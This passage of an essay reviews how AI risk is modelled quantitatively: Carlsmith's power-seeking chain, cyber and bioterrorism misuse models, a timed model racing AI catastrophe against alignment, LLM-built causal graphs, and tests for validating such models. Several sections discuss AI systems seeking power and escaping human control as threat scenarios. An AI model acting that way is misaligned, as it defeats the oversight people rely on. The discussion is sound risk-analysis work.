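This is 3.6 times what the modeller would get by multiplying 10% by 10%. The modeller can avoid this error by drawing lead time as a parent of both failures and estimating their probabilities separately for short and long leads. The graph then also shows a policy option that is easy to miss otherwise. Halving the chance of a short lead would halve the chance of the double failure, even if nobody improved the tests or the security.

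Carlsmith's chain avoids the problem in principle, because each step is conditional on the ones before it, but it is hard to get people to answer the conditional question. If power-seeking has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, AI systems are probably more capable, and governments less effective, than most people now expect. Someone who estimates the probability of the next step with today's systems and governments in mind will put it too low.

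### Estimating the risk from misuse

Models of deliberate misuse can draw on more data than models of AI takeover, because criminals and terrorists already exist. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine acyclic models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates

expected annual harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

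An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its probability of success is the product of each step's conditional probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If an attacker can try several techniques for one step, an OR gate combines them.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues make many of these quantities depend on how well an AI system does on two tests of hacking ability. The test score is a shared parent of these quantities because a system that can solve harder problems can help with many parts of an attack. They also take all the inputs for a simulated case from the same expert, which preserves the dependence between that expert's answers. Suppose an optimist gives two steps a 10% chance each and a pessimist gives them 50% each. The optimist then puts the chance of both steps at 1% and the pessimist puts it at 25%, for an average of 13%. Averaging the experts'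 answers for each step first would give 30% per step and only 9% for both.

To get the inputs, Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to assess a ransomware attack on a small company, and nine agreed. Each gave estimates for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, discussed them with the others, and then revised them. For their other risk models, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. In the ransomware case, its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large as the increase based on Claude's.

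Murray and colleagues estimate that the best AI available in October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The two apparent decreases, in espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, partly reflect how the language model handled uncertainty. For example, an attack might usually cause a loss of $1 million but have a 10% chance of causing a loss of $50 million, which averages $5.9 million. If the language model replaces that with a narrow range around $2 million, the average falls even though the typical loss has doubled. Murray and colleagues call all their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

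A model of bioterrorism shows more clearly how the inputs lead to the result. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the annual chance that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. It compares a baseline with a hypothetical future in which AI helps another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. The table gives the main inputs, with an arrow where the AI scenario changes them.

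| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would succeed outside ideal conditions | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

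Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives about 0.009 successful releases a year in the baseline. Righetti estimates that one release in five would grow into an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.17%. The same calculation for the AI scenario gives 1.4%. Righetti's simulation, which draws the inputs from ranges instead of using these rounded figures, has medians of 0.15% for the baseline and 1.0% for the AI scenario. The report's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but in the model it is a success rate. Using the table's label instead would raise the AI figure to 2.4%.

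The calculation also shows where the extra risk comes from. Biology PhDs account for about 70% of the baseline risk, because more of them have the skills. In the AI scenario, science and engineering graduates account for over 60%, because there are so many of them and the share with the skills rises 11-fold. Safeguards aimed only at trained biologists would miss most of the increase.

Righetti chose the inputs after studying past attacks, interviewing specialists and drawing on a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. The survey's forecasts don't transfer directly to the model because they concern epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*), while Righetti's threshold is 10,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters then reviewed Righetti's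 report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% for the AI scenario.

The 90% range for the AI scenario is 0.15% to 13% a year, so the median alone makes the estimate look more precise than it is. One of the weakest inputs is the number of people who would try, because experts disagree and governments may keep the best evidence secret. Doubling that number for every group would double the result. The ratio between the scenarios is probably more reliable than either figure, since an error that affects both in the same proportion cancels out. Righetti's medians imply roughly a sevenfold increase and the reviewers' medians a sixfold one, though they all used the same model.

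Neither the cyber models nor the bioterrorism model includes feedback from attacks to defences. This makes little difference to a one-year forecast. Over a decade, a constant 1% annual chance would compound to about 10%, but a first attack or a serious attempt would probably lead governments to tighten controls on synthetic DNA and AI. A longer forecast would have to model that response year by year.

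### Adding time to the chain

Carlsmith's chain gives a probability of catastrophe by 2070 but doesn't model when each step happens, so it can't represent a race between catastrophe and the research that might prevent it. To test how much this matters, a modeller with experience in health economics kept Carlsmith's steps but gave each one a duration, in an entry to Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. The model had three possible outcomes, and whichever came first prevented the others: an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), or an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic.

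The inputs came from the modeller's 2022 survey of people concerned about AI risk. To isolate the effect of timing, the modeller fixed each step's probability at the survey average and varied only the dates across thousands of simulated futures. The risk of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

It fell because respondents disagreed a lot about the dates. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057 and the median for alignment was 2060, so a model that used only the medians would always put catastrophe first. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment first. Suppose, for example, that catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and alignment in 2050, 2060 or 2070. Catastrophe comes first in six of the nine combinations and alignment in three. If alignment prevents any later catastrophe, the risk falls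 by a third.

Much of the lost probability moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war, so the drop doesn't mean that humanity is a third safer. The modeller also acknowledged that the model treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, assumes that researchers lack time when they might instead lack money or expertise, and ignores how governments would react. In the model, delaying the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, but that result depends on research continuing at its usual pace during the delay.

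The comments below the entry were mostly praise. The only objection was to the model's use of "s-risk" for permanent totalitarian rule. The commenter argued that the term should refer to suffering on a vast scale, and that a regime could limit people's freedom without causing such suffering. This objection affects what one of the competing outcomes means, but not the arithmetic.

A more serious problem is that the simulation seems to draw each date separately from the survey answers. Suppose one respondent expects catastrophe in 2040 and alignment in 2050, while another expects them in 2070 and 2080. If the simulation mixes their answers, a quarter of its futures will combine the 2070 catastrophe with the 2050 solution and put alignment first, even though both respondents expect catastrophe first. The speed of AI progress affects both dates, so drawing them independently could exaggerate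 the fall in risk. Keeping each respondent's dates together would avoid this, as Murray and colleagues do with each expert's estimates.

### Extracting the graph with a language model

Building these models by hand is slow. In *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, Marx (2026) tried to automate the whole process at a three-day hackathon. A language model first read the 2024 *National Blueprint for Biodefense*, a policy document, and wrote out chains from sources of risk to harms. One chain ran from a shortage of protective equipment to infected health workers, overstretched hospitals and patient deaths.

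The software then looked for nodes with the same meaning in different chains. It compared node labels numerically and sent the most similar pair to a language model, which proposed a shared name. The same model then scored the merger from 0 to 10 in a second call. The software accepted the merger if the score was at least 8 and no loop resulted, then moved on to the next pair. Marx did not settle on a rule for when to stop, although the stopping point determines how detailed the final graph is.

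Next, a language model estimated a low, middle and high probability for each node and the dollar damage from each final harm. The software ran random simulations with these estimates and ranked the nodes in three ways. Betweenness centrality uses only the pattern of arrows. Birnbaum importance is the difference in expected harm between cases where a node is on and cases where it is off. The expected value of partial perfect information estimates how much better a decision would be if the person making it first learned the true value of one input.

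The value of information depends on whether it could change a decision. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two safeguards. Better hospital equipment would certainly prevent 10 units of harm. Stricter laboratory rules would prevent 30 units if leaks are common and none if they are rare, and there is a 25% chance that leaks are common. The rules prevent 7.5 units on average, so the funder buys the equipment. If a study first established whether leaks are common, the funder would choose the rules in a quarter of cases and the equipment in the rest, which would prevent 15 units on average instead of 10. The study is therefore worth up to 5 units. If the rules could never prevent more than 8 units, the study would be worth nothing to this funder, however uncertain the rate of leaks was.

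This is a better guide to what to research than centrality, but the ranking in Marx's pipeline is based on one document and a series of judgements by language models. Marx says he is not an expert on biological risk and could not judge the quality of the extracted chains, and he recommends against using the results to make decisions. Running more simulations reduces random error in the calculation but adds no evidence about the world. Checking the model's output with a second call to the same model is also weaker than asking an independent expert, because the same error can occur in both calls.

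The comparison by Murray and colleagues suggests what those mistakes might be. Their simulated experts varied less than the human ones, and sometimes estimated that a more capable AI system would help attackers less than a less capable one. Narrow ranges are a particular problem for Marx's third ranking. If the language model gives too narrow a range for an input, learning the true value will seem to be worth little, so the pipeline could direct researchers away from the questions on which the model's estimates are least reliable.

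Two simplifications in the pipeline affect the results even if every estimate is good. First, the pipeline uses one probability that a node is active if any of its parents are, so one active cause has the same effect as five. A hospital that has lost both its staff and its electricity gets the same chance of collapse as one that has lost only its staff. Second, the graph cannot contain loops. If two mergers together would create one, the software accepts whichever it processes first and rejects the other, so the order of mergers can determine which feedback the graph loses.

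A shared cause can make the formula for Birnbaum importance overstate the effect of switching a node off. In the earlier example, stolen models and missed dangers are both more common when leads are short, but preventing the thefts would not improve the tests that miss the dangers. To avoid this error, the software has to intervene on the node in Pearl's sense.

### Doing without a single number

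Some researchers use ranges or leave out probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when there is little or no history to learn from. This avoids false precision in each estimate, but multiplying the bands quickly increases the uncertainty. If three steps each have a chance between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three lies between one in a million and one in a thousand.

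Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, do not estimate a probability of extinction. Engineers who analyse failure modes often score each failure for how often it occurs and how easily it can be detected. Sienicki and Sienicki also trace failures and barriers but assign no such calibrated scores. They ask for a separate argument for each step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe, including why people could neither stop the damage nor recover from it.

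They also write the gap between AI capability and human control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

but say that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the subtraction is only a way of organising questions. Even a growing gap would not prove that control was inadequate, because the existing safeguards might still have a comfortable margin. This is more honest than inventing a scale from 0 to 100. The cost is that a funder can't use the analysis to compare a 1% reduction in one risk with a 10% reduction in another.

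A modeller can put probabilities on the arrows that lead to an epidemic or a cyberattack and only written arguments on those that lead from there to extinction, as long as nobody multiplies along the whole path to get a probability of extinction. Researchers can measure how many more people complete a laboratory task with AI help, and they can count ransomware attacks, but they have no comparable data on whether humanity would recover from a takeover.

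## Testing a graph before relying on it

A modeller can test a graph in seven ways before anyone bases a decision on it. Tracing its numbers and checking its units take an afternoon, while the last test, predicting new data, can take years. It makes sense to start with the quick tests, because a graph that fails them isn't ready for the others.

### Tracing the numbers

The first test is to trace each number to a measurement or to the person who estimated it. A number fails if nobody can say where it came from, or if its source measured something else.

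The Longterm Wiki's Feedback Loop and Cascade Model has AI capabilities growing 2.5-fold a year and safety growing 1.2-fold, and it puts the chance of crossing critical thresholds at 10–20%. The easiest of its figures to trace is the $152 billion it gives for corporate investment in AI. According to The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs* (2026), private investment worldwide rose by 127.5% in 2025 to $344.7 billion, which implies about $152 billion in 2024. The wiki therefore mislabels private investment as corporate investment, a broader category that came to $581.7 billion in 2025.

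The wiki cites the AI Security Institute (AISI) for its safety figure. AISI writes that the gap between capabilities and mitigations "is growing fast". That supports the claim that safety is falling behind, but not a rate of 1.2, because the gap would also grow if safety doubled every year and capabilities tripled.

The 2.5 matches Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of how fast pretraining efficiency grows for the largest models. That may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the wiki wrongly treats one ingredient of capability as the whole. METR's time horizon grows much faster. It has recently doubled about every four months, which is an eightfold increase per year.

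The 10–20% figure can only be a judgement, since nobody has a record of past crossings from which to calculate a frequency. A reader would need to know who made the judgement, what counts as a crossing, and what period the figure covers. Without those details, the figure may be a guess by Claude, as Gooen warns about the wiki's uncited percentages. Of the four figures, one has a clear source but the wrong label, one has a source that supports only its direction, and two have no clear source.

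### Units and extreme values

The second test is to check that every quantity has a unit and that the units match wherever the model adds or compares quantities. The cascade model compares growth in capabilities with growth in safety. At its rates, the ratio of capabilities to safety roughly doubles each year and grows 39-fold in five years. If capabilities were measured by METR's time horizon instead, the ratio would grow about 13,000-fold over the same period. Both figures are hard to interpret until someone defines a unit of safety.

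Growth rates are another common source of mistakes. Moosavihaghighi (2025), in *System Dynamics Analysis of AI’s Socioeconomic Impact*, simulated how AI investment might affect jobs, wealth and inequality in the United States. In the paper, investment rises from $3.8 billion in 2000 to about $104 billion in 2024, which is described as annual growth of 105%. The compound rate is about 15%. The larger figure probably comes from dividing the total percentage increase by 25 years. At 105% a year, investment would have passed $100 quadrillion by 2024, roughly a thousand times the world's annual economic output.

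The third test is to set inputs to extreme values that may never occur, because the right answer is often obvious there. In the earlier example of stocks and flows, developers started with 100 units of compute and scrapped 10 units a year. If they stop buying chips, compute falls to zero after ten years and then becomes negative. The equation looked fine while purchases were high, but it now has developers scrapping chips they don't own. Scrapping 10% of the remaining chips each year would fix this, because compute would fall to about 35 units after ten years and never drop below zero.

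Moosavihaghighi reports an "extreme condition test" that only doubles or halves the inputs. Even this limited test gives a result that needs explaining, since social dissatisfaction is higher in both cases. There could be a good reason, but an arrow with the wrong sign could also produce this result. Setting AI investment to zero would be a better test, since job losses caused by new AI should then gradually stop.

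### Varying parameters and redrawing arrows

The fourth test is a sensitivity analysis. A conclusion fails if it holds only for a narrow set of values. The modeller should vary parameters together as well as one at a time. In the earlier model of capacity and a limiter, capacity levels off if the response rate k is greater than the growth rate a. If a starts at 0.5 and k at 1, capacity still levels off when a rises to 0.8 or when k falls to 0.7. It doesn't level off when both change, and testing each change separately would miss this.

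Changing one assumption can shift the AI Futures Model's forecast by several years. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, AI fully automates coding in 2029. Those settings assume that each doubling of the time horizon tends to be easier than the last. If every doubling is equally hard, the date moves to 2034. If the doubling time is also set to about four months, the faster pace of recent years, the date moves back to 2030. Kokotajlo notes that the other settings might have to change too, so these dates only show the size of the effect.

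Readers often can't see whether a model passes this test. Moosavihaghighi ran sensitivity tests but left out the results for brevity, offering them on request. The team that modelled a pause in AI development has not yet run any.

Varying the numbers can't reveal a missing arrow, so the fifth test is to redraw the arrows people dispute and run each version. The graph fails if a defensible change reverses the advice drawn from it. The US model has two loops that could be tested this way. In one, inequality makes the public angry, and politicians respond with taxes and welfare that reduce inequality. In the other, the rich use their wealth to influence politicians, who pass laws that increase inequality. Economists and political scientists could argue for either. Running the model with each loop switched off in turn would show whether the inequality forecast depends on which loop is included.

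Even a small change to a model can shift its estimate. When one modeller added dates to Carlsmith's six steps without changing their probabilities, the estimated risk fell by about a third. A modeller should therefore publish the results of alternative versions alongside the main result, especially if critics have already proposed them.

### Reproducing the past

The sixth test compares the simulation with history. A common measure is the root mean square percentage error. For n years of data, it is

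√[(1/n) × Σ((simulated − actual)/actual)²]

Moosavihaghighi reports a model error of 2.14% for AI investment between 2000 and 2024, 2.83% for unemployment and 0.22% for income inequality. A model that can't reproduce the past has something wrong with it, but a close fit is much weaker evidence that the model is right, because many different structures can produce the same history.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first grows by half each year. Model A has only a reinforcing loop. Model B adds a balancing loop that stops growth at 1,000.

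| Year | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.06 | 5.04 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 25.0 |
| 12 | 130 | 115 |
| 16 | 657 | 397 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 769 |

The models differ by at most 2.4% over the first eight years. If B is right, someone who tests A in year 8 will find that it fits very well, then use it to predict more than four times the true value for year 20. An error of 2% therefore can't show whether a balancing loop exists, which is often what people want to know about AI. It also can't show which way an arrow points. If investment and revenue have risen together, a model in which revenue drives investment and one in which investment drives revenue may both fit.

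The fit is even weaker evidence for the model if the modeller used the same data to set the parameters. Moosavihaghighi doesn't explain how the parameters were chosen, but describes the fit for inequality as "excellent calibration", which suggests that the historical data helped to set them. The model has at least a dozen adjustable parameters, and the series it reproduces are mostly smooth. In the slides, Moosavihaghighi labels the fit for investment a "highly reliable forecast", but every year in the comparison had already happened.

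### Predicting data the model has not seen

The seventh test is to predict data that was not used to build the model. This data can come from the past. For example, a modeller with data for 2000 to 2024 can set the parameters using the years up to 2019, then predict the last five. Moosavihaghighi did not hold back any years for such a test.

The US model's investment projections can now be tested against newer data. The model projects AI investment of $152 billion in 2035 if current trends continue, and more than $200 billion if American companies spend aggressively to compete with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), private investment in the United States had already reached $285.9 billion in 2025, nearly twice the main projection for 2035. If the projected growth were spread evenly, the model's figure for 2025 would be about $108 billion,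 which is 62% too low.

The two definitions of investment may differ slightly, so the exact error is uncertain, but that difference seems unlikely to explain most of it. The study is about jobs and inequality rather than catastrophe, and its failure on investment doesn't refute the rest of its graph. The failure does show that a model can fit past data with an error of 2% and still be off by around 60% a year later.

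A prediction is also a weak test if the competing models all make it. In the example above, data for year 9 would barely distinguish A from B, while data for year 16 would decide between them. Before waiting for new data, a modeller should work out when the models' predictions start to diverge.

### The record of compute-based forecasts

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence based on computing power have a longer record. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared the speed of computers with the number of operations the human brain performs each second. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, and forecast the arrival of AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE also started from the brain.

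| Forecast | When made | Date predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 |
| Moravec, revised | 1999 | 2040 |
| Kurzweil and Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's settings | 2023 | 2040 |
| Full Takeoff Model, with newer data | By 2025 | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| GATE, median settings | 2025 | 2034 |

Davidson's date moved by around a decade because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than expected. The AI Futures Project thinks the approach has a surprisingly good record, and that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg did well compared with their contemporaries. That is partly right, since all three took the possibility of AGI seriously when few others did. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and the other dates look good mainly because they are close to what forecasters expect now. Many of those forecasters use similar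 models, so the agreement is partly circular. The growth of compute has tested the inputs to these models, but not the assumption that a given amount of compute is enough for AGI.

The AI Futures Project, which relies on METR's time horizon instead of the brain, also had to correct the model it built for the scenario *AI 2027*. One version of that model predicted that an AI could outperform a project's best programmers by January 2027. The new model, released in December 2025, predicted December 2031. The developers gave a rough breakdown of the five-year difference.

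| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in the project's compute and staff | 1 year later |
| Compute for experiments becomes an input to progress | 1 year later |

The first change had several causes. The old model didn't properly include diminishing returns to software research, so permanently doubling research productivity would have permanently doubled the rate of progress. The developers hadn't realised they were assuming this. The old model also overestimated how much AI would help in the years before full automation, and a bug caused about half of that overestimate.

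About three of the five years therefore came from how the model worked rather than from the values fed into it. Varying the old parameters would not have revealed that experiments needed their own node. Lifland allows for such mistakes by adjusting the model's result. The size of the adjustment is a guess, but making no adjustment would assume that the graph has no missing arrows. With Lifland's settings, the new model's median for full coding automation was late 2030, but Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032, mostly because of possible errors in the model and shortages of data. Lifland had similarly adjusted the old model's result from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

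### The dispute over World Dynamics

Economists and system dynamicists argued about most of these problems half a century ago. In *World Dynamics* (1971), Forrester simulated the world with a few stocks, including population, capital, pollution and natural resources. The economist William Nordhaus attacked the book in a 1973 paper titled "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He complained that Forrester predicted a 1990 peak in the world's material standard of living without referring to economic theory or evidence (quoted in MacroBusiness, *Dr Keen*, 2020). Bardi, who defends this kind of model, says the attack was also aimed at *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that grew out of Forrester's work.

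Nordhaus was in effect saying that the model failed the first test. Forrester, Low and Mass replied in about 20 pages in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974). Any modeller in this position can argue that raw data can make a correct arrow look wrong. For example, suppose more food raises birth rates when everything else stays the same. Well-fed countries may still have lower birth rates, because they also tend to have more schooling and better access to contraception. A critic who compares the arrow's plus sign with a chart of food and births will then wrongly conclude that the modeller made a mistake. This argument defends only the arrow's sign, so the modeller still has to show where its strength came from.

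Living standards kept rising after 1990, so Forrester's prediction of a peak failed. *The Limits to Growth* is harder to judge because it contained several scenarios, and the famous ones put the collapse in the twenty-first century. Comparing those scenarios with data from the decades of growth before a collapse is like comparing models A and B in year 8. A close match would show that the model got the growth roughly right, but a model without limits might have done so too.

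Events that seem to confirm a model can also fit other explanations. Nordhaus (1992) attributed the interest in *The Limits to Growth* partly to worries about population and pollution, and to rising oil prices after 1973. A model of scarce resources would lead people to expect expensive oil, but an embargo by oil producers would also raise prices.

Critics also tried changing the model. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, examined two important modifications of it and concluded that Forrester and Dennis Meadows, who led the 1972 study, generally overstated how suitable their model was for policy. Modellers of AI risk would probably face similar criticism if they published one graph and left others to find out how much the results depended on it. Economists have faced such criticism too. In an article published by MacroBusiness, Steve Keen argues that Nordhaus's later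 work on climate change had too little data behind it.

### Do precise numbers hide doubt or expose it?

A deeper objection to simulation is that numbers make vague concepts look precise. Readers of the pause model, for example, may argue over whether public anger should be 0.4 or 0.5 and forget that the scale has no clear meaning.

WillPetillo and colleagues reply that being specific is different from being confident. To build their model of a pause, they had to turn loose ideas into something they could calculate with, and their list of things they knew they didn't understand grew. They think a model should describe one simplified part of a larger problem, and that anyone who dislikes the result can look for the assumption that produced it.

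The *AI 2027* model's developers could find and correct their mistaken assumption about diminishing returns because they had written the model down as equations. A forecaster who relied on intuition could have made the same mistake for years without anyone noticing. Even Nordhaus said, in an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, that the real contribution of Forrester, Meadows and their colleagues was to try to make explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression.

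But the same history also supports the objection. January 2027 looked just as precise before the developers found the mistake as December 2031 did afterwards, so a reader who saw only the date couldn't tell that anything was wrong. People who read about a model in a news story or policy brief usually get one number and none of the arguments behind it, so they don't have to face each assumption the way the model's builders do when they write the equations.

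The reply therefore holds when outsiders can see the equations, change the inputs and trace a surprising result to its cause. The pause model meets the first two conditions, since its users can adjust the parameters and read the documentation. It only partly meets the third, because its scales don't correspond to anything a critic could measure. The objection holds when a number has no definition or source that anyone could challenge, as with the cascade model's 1.2-fold growth in safety. Without a definition of what is growing, nobody could show that the true figure is 1.4.
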